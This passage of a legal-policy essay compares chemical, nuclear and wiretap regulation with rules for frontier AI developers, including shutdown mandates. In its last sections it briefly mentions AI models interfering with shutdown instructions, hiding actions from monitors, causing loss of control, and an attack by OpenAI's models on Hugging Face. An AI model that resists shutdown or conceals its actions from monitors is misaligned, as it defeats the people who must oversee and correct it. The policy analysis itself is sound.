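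The employer must respond to every recommendation and document the outcome. It can reject one for a sound reason, such as that another measure protects workers equally well. It must also schedule the work and tell the affected employees. A team must update the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep every version for as long as the process exists.

Two other duties test whether the analysis was right. The employer must start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so. At least every three years, it must also certify that it has audited its own compliance. Its own staff may do the audit, whereas Illinois will require AI developers to use outside auditors.

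Employees and their representatives have a right to read the hazard analysis and the information behind it. OSHA inspectors can read it too, but may need a warrant if the employer refuses entry. The employer doesn't have to publish the analysis. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but gives them no similar right to read a developer's risk assessments.

### From a chlorine container to a worst case

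EPA's rule (40 C.F.R. Part 68) requires a company to have a risk management program and to file a summary of it, called a risk management plan, with EPA. The rule applies if a process holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, compared with 1,500 pounds under OSHA's standard. Both rules count containers as one process if they are stored close enough together to be involved in the same release.

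| Chlorine in the process | OSHA standard | EPA rule | EPA worst-case release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 150-pound cylinder | Not covered | Not covered | None required |
| One 2,000-pound container | Covered | Not covered | None required |
| Four 2,000-pound containers | Covered | Covered | 200 pounds a minute |
| One 180,000-pound rail car | Covered | Covered | 18,000 pounds a minute |

The paper mill keeps one 2,000-pound container in use and three in reserve beside it, so it has 8,000 pounds and falls under both rules. Its worst case counts only the largest amount in a single vessel or pipe. The regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, requires companies to assume that a toxic gas escapes completely in 10 minutes, so one container releases 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 pounds a minute. The mill can lower the figure if a written procedure limits how much the vessel holds,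 or if something slows the gas without power or human action, such as an enclosed building. A scrubber that needs electricity does not lower the figure, because the worst case assumes that such equipment fails.

The mill then calculates how far the gas would travel before it became too dilute to cause serious harm. EPA sets the threshold concentration for each chemical (0.0087 milligrams per liter for chlorine) and generally requires the mill to assume a light wind and stable air, which keep the gas close to the ground. The mill draws a circle with that distance as its radius and estimates how many people live inside it. In 2024 EPA found that about 90% of worst-case distances for toxic substances were six miles or less.

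The company must also describe an alternative scenario, a more likely accident that would still affect people offsite. For example, a worker might break a fitting while changing containers, letting out 15 pounds of chlorine a minute until an automatic valve shuts after 10 minutes. The mill may count the valve's effect, so the release in this scenario is 150 pounds, or 7.5% of the worst case.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes three levels of further work, depending on the threat to the community. A process qualifies for the lightest, Program 1, if it has had no accident with offsite consequences in five years and no homes, schools or other public places lie within its worst-case distance. If the paper mill has neighbors that close, it goes into Program 3, because OSHA's standard also covers the mill, and it must have a prevention program almost identical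 to OSHA's.

Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* points out that under EPA's worst-case method, a gas's release rate depends only on the mass stored. Engineers who study a credible worst case usually model how a vessel would rupture. EPA's method is therefore a poor forecast, but it is easy to check and hard for a company to manipulate. The method also matters for free speech, because a company that reports 200 pounds a minute is applying a formula and does not have to believe such an accident is likely.

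### From public filing to reading room

The 1990 amendments required companies to send their plans to federal, state and local authorities and made the plans available to the public. Congress expected informed neighbors to press companies for improvements and prepare for emergencies. The first plans were due in June 1999, and EPA had intended to put them online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. EPA agreed not to post the worst-case data, but anyone else could have requested it under federal freedom-of-information law and posted it.

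Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. It blocked public requests for the worst-case data while the government studied the risks and benefits of releasing it. The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) examined the danger of posting the data online and, according to EPA's 2026 account, found that gathering otherwise public facts in one place helps criminals identify targets. EPA's own assessment, also from 2000, found that public disclosure of the plans would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents.

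The rules that followed let people read the restricted data on paper in federal reading rooms. A visitor can see plans for a limited number of facilities anywhere in the country, and for every plant whose danger zone reaches the area where she lives or works. She may take notes but not make copies. EPA now concedes that even large states have few reading rooms, and that most are far from the communities at risk.

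The restriction applies to officials who hold the data, and companies may still publish their own worst-case scenarios. This makes the 1999 act easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on companies' speech, and it distinguishes these plans from security plans that are secret from the start. Congress treated a spoken summary to neighbors as safer than a national database, and the act required each covered company to hold a public meeting within 180 days to describe its plan and summarize the worst case. Small businesses could post a summary instead.

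### The 2024 rule and its reconsideration

EPA has since revised its rules three times on what companies must tell the public themselves. In 2017 it required them to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days, and to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident. In 2019 it dropped the duty to answer requests, citing the Justice Department's report, but kept the meeting. In 2024 it restored that duty, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the plant. It also put most of the unrestricted data in its own online tool.

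When a plant's design no longer met current industry codes, the 2024 rule required the company to record certain safety recommendations it had declined and to share those records with neighbors on request. This duty comes closer than any other in the chemical rules to making a company explain a contested safety judgment to the public. The rule also required outside audits after some accidents and made many refineries and chemical makers study safer technologies.

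EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule. In February 2026 it published a proposal that Holland & Knight called a "near-complete reversal." The proposal would remove the duty to disclose declined recommendations, and it would either end the outside audits at once or keep a modified version for ten years. Companies would have to study safer technologies only when designing new processes. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described these changes as a proposal.

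The most useful change for AI regulators is that companies would no longer have to answer neighbors' requests for information. EPA would instead publish the information through its own tool, which would have no map and could be searched only by county or facility name. EPA justifies this on grounds of cost and security, not free speech, but the approach would also avoid making a company address the public. A state could likewise collect an AI developer's risk summary and publish a version itself. The developer might still object to publication, an issue the D.C. Circuit left undecided in *Full Value*, but it would find it harder to argue that the state had compelled its speech.

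The evidence behind the security argument for all these limits is thin. EPA cites research that found 84 intentional attacks on chemical and petrochemical facilities worldwide, and no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s. The agency says it knows of no data linking the release of such information to crime. But officials have restricted the worst-case data since 1999, so we cannot tell from this record what would have happened if anyone could have searched the data online.

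### Whether the programs prevent accidents

The evidence that these programs reduce accidents is weak. EPA defends its 2026 proposal by citing a decline in reportable accidents between 2014 and 2023. The Environmental Protection Network replies in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that this decline came before the main provisions of the 2024 rule took effect, so it cannot show that they are unnecessary. The group also counts 335 accidents with effects outside the plant in those years. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports an increase of nearly 50% in releases that injured or killed people. Total accidents could have fallen while harmful ones rose.

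None of these figures isolates the effect of the programs. A good study would compare covered plants with similar plants outside the rules, but plants below the thresholds hold less of the chemical, which is the most important difference. Every large plant has had to comply since the 1990s, so there is no obvious control group. EPA also says it has little data on local programs that go further, such as those in New Jersey and Contra Costa County, California.

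EPA lacks good estimates of how many accidents a rule prevents, so it calculates how many the rule would need to prevent to cover its cost. It estimates that the full set of duties to study and adopt safer technology would cost the affected plants $208.9 million a year. Accidents at those plants caused an average of $277.57 million a year in measured damage between 2014 and 2023. The duties would therefore have to prevent about 75% of that damage to cover their cost, and EPA knows of no evidence that they would prevent even half.

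That calculation measures the burden better than the benefit. It leaves out damage that EPA could not put a price on, and a ten-year average is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, which might happen once in a century. Among 43 refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, to make gasoline components, six caused 89% of the measured accident costs. EPA infers that most of the others manage their risks well, but some may only have been lucky, which is hard to rule out when severe accidents are this rare. Frontier AI regulators face a worse version of this problem because they have no long record of catastrophes to average.

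### The free-speech case was about a poster

OSHA's leading free-speech case concerned a poster that informs employees of their legal rights. Lake Butler Apparel, a Florida clothing manufacturer with more than 100 sewing machine operators, refused to display it. During a 1972 inspection, the company's president said he had deliberately left it off the wall because it was "detrimental to his business". OSHA proposed a $50 penalty.

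In *Lake Butler Apparel Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1975), the Fifth Circuit dismissed an employer's First Amendment argument in a single paragraph, calling it "seemingly nonsensical". The court reasoned that if the government can make safety rules, it can require an employer to post them where workers will see them. The poster sets out what the law requires and does not reflect the employer's views. The employer could still criticize the law, and was doing so in court.

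A court today would probably take the argument more seriously, because *NIFLA* held that a state-drafted notice can alter a speaker's message. But it would probably reach the same result, since a summary of workplace safety rights is factual and less controversial than abortion. OSHA still requires employers to display the poster.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result in 2013 on a poster about the right to join a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections and bargaining, had ordered most private employers to display the poster and treated refusal as an unfair labor practice. White explains in *D.C. Circuit Invalidates NLRB Posting Rule* that the court relied on section 8(c) of the National Labor Relations Act, which bars the board from treating an employer's speech as an unfair labor practice unless it is coercive. The court held that this protection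 includes a right not to spread the board's message. It used First Amendment cases to interpret the statute but did not hold that the poster violated the Constitution. Section 8(c) does not apply to OSHA, so the ruling does not directly undermine *Lake Butler*.

Neither case is much help to a court considering a hazard analysis, which contains the employer's own judgments rather than text supplied by the government. *Lake Butler* would be more useful to a state defending a duty to post notices of employees' rights than one defending a duty to assess catastrophic risk.

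### Measured quantities and open questions

A process hazard analysis and an AI catastrophic-risk assessment both predict accidents, and both depend partly on opinion. Two teams at the paper mill could disagree about whether a second valve is worthwhile, but they would agree that the container holds 2,000 pounds, that wet chlorine corrodes steel, and that the gas is dangerous above a known concentration. EPA's worst-case analysis removes most of the remaining disagreement because the agency prescribes the formula.

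AI developers have far fewer established methods for estimating harm than chemical plants do. A developer assessing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon can measure how many expert-level questions the model answers correctly, but no agreed formula converts a score of 80% into a probability of an attack or a number of deaths. The tests may also miss practical skills that an attacker would need, or understate what the model can do with better prompting. Because developers set their own thresholds, two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions while both complied with the law.

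This difference affects the First Amendment argument more than the usefulness of the exercise. Planning for an uncertain hazard is still sensible, and chemical engineers did it before they had good data. But when no rule supplies the assumptions, a company has a stronger claim that the state is compelling its opinion. Courts have objected to required risk reports partly because those reports demand predictive judgments.

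Chemical companies, like banks and investment advisers, also face rules on the underlying conduct. OSHA can penalize a company for a corroded pipe, and the Clean Air Act separately imposes a general duty to prevent accidental releases, whatever a company's plan contains. A state relying on this precedent for AI could require developers to test for named dangers, fix serious problems they find, and keep the analysis for inspectors. It could still ask for a public summary but should not assume that the chemical rules have settled whether it can compel one.

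## Security plans that must be written but kept secret

Federal officials restrict access to the worst-case data from chemical plants, but the companies that filed the data may still publish them. Federal rules are stricter for nuclear plants, whose owners must write a security plan and may not publish it. About 3,200 high-risk chemical sites were under a similar federal rule until 2023. Companies under these rules have little reason to complain that the government is forcing them to speak to the public. But the secrecy requirement restricts what people may say, and the First Amendment limits such restrictions too.

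### How a nuclear plant plans for an attack

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses U.S. nuclear power plants and must approve four security plans for each one, covering physical protection, guard training, the response to an attack and computer security. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the plans must protect against the "design basis threat", the strongest attack a plant has to be ready to stop. The eCFR definition includes an insider, a bomb in a truck or boat, and a cyberattack. The public text omits the number of attackers to expect, and plants learn such details in confidence.

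Suppose either of two pumps, in separate buildings, can cool a reactor. Saboteurs would have to disable both to damage the core, so the plant treats the two pumps as one "target set". If attackers would need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the second pump, the alarms, doors and guards must stop them in less than eight. The plan would therefore record where the guards wait and how long each door holds, which an attacker would want to know.

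The rule also requires that an intruder normally have to pass at least two physical barriers to reach vital equipment, and that the control room resist bullets. The NRC does not approve the written procedures that guards follow daily, but its inspectors may read them, and a plant must show on request that its staff can carry out the plan. Each plant also faces a mock attack, called a force-on-force exercise, at least once every three years.

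The NRC is now loosening these checks. In April 2026 the commission voted for a security inspection program that uses about half the previous resources, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Plants will take over running the mock attacks by 2028 while NRC staff observe, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In June, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed dropping the minimum of ten armed responders per plant and cutting tactical drills from four a year to two. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. No final rule seems to have appeared by late November.

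### Who must keep the plan secret

In 1980 Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. It directs the NRC to prohibit unauthorized disclosure of a plant's detailed security measures if disclosure could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. The NRC calls this material Safeguards Information. It is not classified, but anyone who sees it must need it for a specific task and must generally pass a criminal background check. Plants must lock up paper copies and keep electronic ones on standalone computers. Looser handling rules (10 C.F.R. 73.23) cover certain less dangerous materials and facilities.

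The duty of secrecy (10 C.F.R. 73.21) binds the plant's owner and any other person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information. Section 147 allows civil penalties even against people who hold no license, with a statutory maximum of $100,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or 20 if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Congress also required the NRC to impose only the minimum restrictions needed and barred it from using the section to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments.

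Outsiders can learn that security at nuclear power plants has changed without learning the details. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to strengthen their security plans and finished approving the new versions in October 2004. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) mentions increased patrols among the results but withholds the specifics as Safeguards Information.

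### Chemical sites, and a program that lapsed

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007, under 6 C.F.R. Part 27. To screen sites, the program first required any that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical to report it. The National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program* puts the list at about 300 chemicals, including chlorine. A paper mill with 8,000 pounds of chlorine would have had to file a report.

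The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later ran the program for the department, then decided whether the site was high-risk and placed it in one of four tiers. A high-risk site had to assess its vulnerabilities and write a site security plan that met 18 performance standards, in areas such as fencing, access control, cybersecurity and background checks. The agency expected more of sites in the higher tiers and inspected each site before approving its plan. Congress barred it from rejecting a plan merely because a particular measure was missing, so the mill could have proposed cameras and a fast police response instead of more guards, if the combination met the standards.

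The agency protected these plans as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, a label that also covered the screening reports, the vulnerability assessments and the agency's letters about them. Only people with a need to know could see them. The rule (6 C.F.R. 27.400) also bound anyone else who obtained material that they knew or should have known was protected.

Congress let the program expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long, CFATS, for now* (2023). The Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes the program as discontinued. Owners now decide what security they need. The government has also stopped checking about 500,000 workers and visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which CISA officials and industry representatives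 called the most serious loss. CISA still offers voluntary help, but its chemical security support staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025.

The statute behind the secrecy rule expired with the rest of the program, so the government probably could not now penalize someone for disclosing an old plan. Little is known about what the country lost when the program ended. CISA told the auditors that it had not assessed the effects. The auditors also wanted to review the program's old data, but CISA no longer keeps them in a readily accessible form.

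### The company's claim and everyone else's

A company that must file a sealed plan has a weak compelled-speech claim. Only the regulator and a few cleared people read the plan, so nobody will mistake it for the company's message to the public. The courts in *Sindel* and *Full Value* both relied on that kind of limited audience. The plan also directs physical conduct, such as where guards stand and which doors lock. An agency that can reject a plan has more control over its contents than the tax authorities had over Sindel's form, and neither case involved a power to reject. But an official who rejects a nuclear plant's plan is objecting to the plant's defenses, which the NRC could regulate directly.

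Companies' behavior fits this analysis, though it proves little about the law. The National Association of Manufacturers sued over the conflict-minerals description, but it told its members about the government's plea to revive the chemical program. Industry representatives told CISA that ending the program posed a significant risk, though they may simply have valued the government's help in vetting workers.

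The secrecy rule raises a harder question because it forbids true statements on the basis of their content. The answer depends largely on who is speaking, and a guard or contractor who accepts access to the plan has a weak free-speech claim. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former intelligence officer give up the profits from a book he published without the agency review he had agreed to. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the Court said that people who voluntarily take on a duty of confidentiality get less protection than unwilling members of the public.

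A reporter who receives a leaked plan never took on that duty. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Court overturned a newspaper's criminal conviction for accurately reporting that a state commission was conducting a confidential inquiry into a judge. The government would argue that a map of guard positions is far more dangerous than a judge's name, and a court might well agree. Even so, the rule is most open to attack where the words "receives, or acquires" apply it to reporters as well as guards.

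No reported decision seems to address whether either secrecy rule violates the First Amendment. The closest case under the Atomic Energy Act came in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a different part of the act, which covers nuclear weapons data. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled.

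In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to cut overnight missions despite a warning about hijackings. The agency later fired him for disclosing what its regulations called sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that he could still claim whistleblower protection. Federal employees lose that protection if a disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law", and the Court held that an agency regulation is not a law in this sense. An NRC inspector might be able to use the same argument, because Congress also left it to the NRC to write the ban on disclosing Safeguards Information. A guard employed by a private company could not, because the statute protects only federal workers.

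Critics have also sued for more access, without much success. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group opposed to the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, sought a closed hearing on how a terrorist attack could affect spent fuel stored there. The NRC refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2011.

Secrecy can hide negligence as well as the positions of guards. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty, and a New York television station showed the video. The NRC had received a warning months earlier but had not confirmed it. A video of sleeping guards probably reveals no protected details, but a guard who could go to prison for being wrong about that has a strong reason to say nothing.

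### Publishing a framework with parts removed

California and Illinois instead require frontier AI developers to publish their frameworks, minus what they need to redact. Neither act appears to have a counterpart to the rule that binds anyone who acquires Safeguards Information. If a reporter obtains the full version of a framework, the developer may have a claim against the employee who leaked it, but the state has no penalty for the reporter. These laws therefore avoid most of the free-speech problem that secrecy creates, but they give developers a stronger compelled-speech claim.

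Redaction reduces that claim only a little. For security, a developer could black out where its model weights are stored while publishing a rule that two employees must approve any copy of them. But it must still publish the rest, including its views on which capabilities would be catastrophic, because the redaction clause covers dangerous or commercially valuable information and does not exempt opinions the developer would rather keep private.

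The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are closer to the nuclear model, except that the duty of secrecy applies to the officials who receive them, as with the chemical worst-case data. A developer can therefore publish its own summary.

### If a legislature chose sealed filing

If a state instead required developers to file the whole framework with the attorney general, who would keep it secret, their free-speech claim would be nearly as weak as a nuclear plant's. Developers could also write more frankly, since competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers would not be reading, and the state could demand more detail than any company would put on a website. The state could exempt the filings from public records law and still leave developers and their employees free to talk. If it also penalized anyone who repeated a filing, it would be adopting the part of the nuclear model that is hardest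 to defend.

The main loss from sealing safety frameworks would be outside criticism. In February 2026, The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments because those commitments were public. If frameworks were sealed, only the attorney general, the developer's staff and perhaps an auditor could compare a developer's conduct with its commitments. The ban on misleading people about compliance would also be harder to enforce, because outsiders could not check a company's claims against its framework.

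The public can still criticize nuclear security rules because the NRC publishes the standard and keeps secret only how each plant meets it. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and others asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the published definition of the design basis threat because it left out attacks from the air. They lost in 2009, but they had been able to read the rule they challenged. In June 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* warned that the NRC's proposal, which was also public, would make plants more vulnerable. The AI laws contain no such public standard. Each developer sets its own thresholds in its framework, so a state that kept the framework secret would also keep the standard secret. To preserve public debate, the legislature would first have to write some standards itself, such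 as which dangers a developer must test for and what it must do if a model fails.

Sealed filing also depends heavily on the regulator. The NRC has inspectors at every plant and decades of experience, yet outsiders cannot easily tell whether halving its inspection resources has weakened any particular plant's defenses. Its outside expert committee will not check this either, because the NRC considers physical security and mock attacks outside the committee's work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). A state AI office would start with far fewer people and less expertise. If its budget were cut as CISA's was, the public would have no published frameworks to fall back on. Illinois's outside auditors, who can read unredacted documents, would be a partial substitute.

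The case for secrecy is also weaker for most of an AI framework than for a nuclear security plan. A saboteur could use a list of guard positions, but knowing that a developer tests whether its models can help build biological weapons does not make such a weapon easier to build. The exceptions are the measures that protect model weights and detailed test results, which could show a thief or a terrorist where to start. A state could require developers to file those parts under seal and publish the rest. Outsiders could then compare a developer's conduct with its promises, though the developer would still have a compelled-speech claim against the published part.

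## Capabilities a company must build in: wiretap access and AI shutdown

A capability mandate requires a company to build a system that can do a stated thing on demand. In the 1990s, Congress required telephone carriers to make their networks easy for police to tap. A bill introduced in July 2026 would require AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Governments can defend these duties as rules about conduct more easily than they can defend a duty to write a risk assessment. Free-speech objections arise mainly when the company must write computer code to comply, or when an official orders it to use the capability.

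### What a telephone network must be able to do

Police could once tap a telephone by finding the copper wire to a caller's home. Cell phones and features such as call forwarding made this harder. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the FBI told Congress that technology had kept police from fully carrying out authorized surveillance in 183 instances. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

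Suppose police get a court order to listen to one customer's calls. Under 47 U.S.C. 1002, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* (2011), the carrier's network must be able to do four things:

- separate her calls from everyone else's so that police can intercept them;
- give police the information that identifies each call, such as the number she dialed;
- deliver both in a form that police can send to their own offices;
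- do all this unobtrusively, without exposing other customers' calls or revealing the tap.

CALEA does not authorize any wiretap. Police still need a warrant to hear a conversation, or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant to collect only a list of numbers. Under Section 1004, nobody, including the police, may activate an interception inside a carrier's switching premises unless one of the carrier's employees takes part.

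CALEA leaves the engineering to the industry and does not let law enforcement require a specific design or stop a carrier from adopting a new feature. An industry association can write a technical standard, and a carrier that follows it counts as compliant. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write a better one. If no standard exists, a carrier may launch a service but must still meet the four requirements.

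The act also limits a carrier's duty to decrypt messages to cases where the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier therefore has no such duty when customers encrypt their own messages or when it never holds the keys.

Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for the changes. Equipment installed by January 1, 1995 counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it, unless the government agreed to pay for modifying it. Carriers generally pay for newer equipment. But if the FCC finds that compliance is not "reasonably achievable", the government must cover the extra cost or excuse the carrier. A court can order a carrier to comply only if police have no reasonable alternative and compliance is reasonably achievable. Under the U.S. Code (2022), the court can then impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of violation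 after the order.

### Two lawsuits without a speech claim

The telecommunications industry spent two years on its first standard and negotiated with the FBI over it. The FBI and the Justice Department then asked the FCC for nine more capabilities, known as the punch list. The FCC added four in full and two in part. Carriers' trade associations sued, as did civil liberties groups including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

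Telecom trade groups and privacy organizations argued that the FCC had gone beyond the statute, neglected privacy and ignored cost. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit agreed with them about four capabilities from the FBI's "punch list". One would have made carriers hand over every digit a customer dialed after a call connected. Those digits could include an account number entered on a bank's automated line, yet police would have needed only the weaker order meant for telephone numbers. The four items would also have added $414 million to an estimated cost of $916 million, an increase of about 45%, and the FCC never explained why that was acceptable. The court upheld two requirements from the industry's own standard, which covered the location of cell towers and data sent in packets. In 2002 the FCC reinstated the four items with a fuller explanation.

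The second case arose after the FCC extended CALEA to providers of broadband and internet phone service. Universities, libraries, technology companies and some of the same civil liberties groups sued. The D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) lists three arguments, all about the statute: that broadband was an "information service", which CALEA exempts; that the FCC had failed to classify internet phone service; and that the rule reached private networks such as a university's. The court ruled 2–1 for the FCC. Judge Edwards dissented because he thought the FCC had made the exemption meaningless.

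Neither opinion mentions a First Amendment claim, and the American Council on Education's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* in the second case cites no First Amendment decision. EFF knew the argument, having claimed in the 1990s that computer code is speech. But both cases challenged FCC orders, and the lawyers had promising arguments that the orders misread the statute. The cases therefore show how to challenge a capability mandate, but not whether one would survive a free-speech challenge.

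The reply brief helps separate a duty to have a capability from an order to use it. Internet providers already had to help police carry out wiretap orders, even if CALEA did not apply to them. The challengers therefore said the dispute was only about whether providers would attach equipment when an order arrived or rebuild their networks in advance for taps that might never come. Congress can impose either duty without the other.

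### The security of built-in access

A capability built for the police can also attract intruders. A Chinese hacking campaign called Salt Typhoon breached at least nine U.S. telecommunications companies and their systems for handling lawful access requests, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the intruders copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

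In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) notes that the ruling suggested a carrier could break the law by failing to adopt certain security practices. Ten months later, under a new chairman, the FCC rescinded the ruling by a two-to-one vote, calling it unlawful and ineffective and saying that carriers had since shown stronger security (FCC 2025). In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the carriers' trade groups welcomed the change, arguing that carriers needed to respond quickly to new threats.

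The FCC's narrower reading is plausible because section 1004 covers who can activate a tap and does not mention the security of the whole network. Some older FCC rules for wiretap systems also require a small compliance program. According to the Government Accountability Office, carriers must supervise the employees involved, prevent unauthorized interceptions, keep records and file their policies with the FCC. Even so, Congress ordered carriers to build access into their networks without clearly requiring them to protect the rest of the network from intruders.

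An intruder could use an AI shutdown control to cut off a service that hospitals or power companies relied on, though not to read anyone's messages. A legislature that requires such a control should therefore also require the company to secure it.

### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Full shutdown meant ending the training and operation of the model and of any versions the developer controlled. A company that had released its weights would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. The developer would also have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt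 critical infrastructure.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it selected models by size and cost without considering how people used them. None of the three current state laws requires a shutdown capability, although a developer that promised one in its framework would have to keep that promise.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal version on July 23, 2026. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed the attack by its models days earlier. In August, Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9917, as under deliberation. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

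The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others access to a model developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could change these definitions by rule. The bill separates the duty to have a shutdown capability from an order to use it:

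| | Duty to have the capability | Order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Continuously, under a rule that DHS must write within 90 days | After DHS determines that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| What the company must do | Be able to stop or shut down the model, and to cut off all users or particular ones | Take the action DHS orders, which must be proportionate, then preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it has complied |
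| Appeal | None specified | To DHS within 48 hours, and to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $20 million a day |

Covered incidents include unintended model conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control, even if no one is hurt. An AI agent that hid one action from its monitor could therefore qualify, though DHS's response would have to be proportionate. The bill excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but reached a real company, so OpenAI and DHS could have disagreed about whether the exclusion applied.

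### Free design, and the objection from code

CALEA and the two AI bills are most alike in that each specifies a function and lets the company decide how to provide it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could comply by keeping a tested procedure for disconnecting them and having staff on call with the authority to use it. The developer would not have to make any statement about how dangerous the model is, so a court could reasonably treat the requirement as regulation of conduct, like a rule that a factory machine must have an emergency stop.

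The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies less protection than CALEA does. It does not bar the government from mandating designs, reimburse companies' costs, or guarantee that following an industry standard counts as compliance. DHS must publish voluntary standards within 180 days, but its binding rule is due within 90, so companies might have to build the capability before they know what the government recommends. The bill also requires DHS to consider whether shutdowns could disrupt critical infrastructure, but does not expressly require companies to secure the shutdown controls.

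Apple made the main free-speech argument against capability mandates in 2016. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The FBI could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. A federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple estimated the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

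Apple argued that code is speech, so an order to write code compels speech and must survive strict scrutiny. The order also required the company to write software that contradicted its public position on customers' security. The government replied that the software would perform a function inside one phone and communicate nothing to the public. Apple's statutory argument relied partly on CALEA, which exempts information services and does not let law enforcement dictate designs.

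No court resolved the speech argument. The government withdrew its request in March 2016 because someone else had found a way into the phone. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request a month earlier, but he based his decision on the All Writs Act and on what Congress had declined to enact.

In its broadest form, Apple's argument would subject too many rules to strict scrutiny. Nearly every modern machine runs on software, so the argument would cover a rule that a car's brakes must engage when the driver presses the pedal. It would also cover CALEA itself, since a carrier needs code to isolate a call. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a more workable approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but applied intermediate scrutiny to a restriction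 aimed at what the program did. A shutdown mandate would probably pass that test, because the government has a strong interest in stopping a dangerous system and the developer can choose the design.

Apple's narrower objection, that the government was making it build a particular tool it considered harmful, could matter more if DHS wrote detailed rules. If DHS required developers to train their models to accept shutdown instead of installing a control outside the model, developers would have to change how their models respond to instructions, and courts have not settled whether a model's outputs are the developer's speech. DHS could avoid much of that dispute by requiring only a working external control.

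### Stopping a service people speak through

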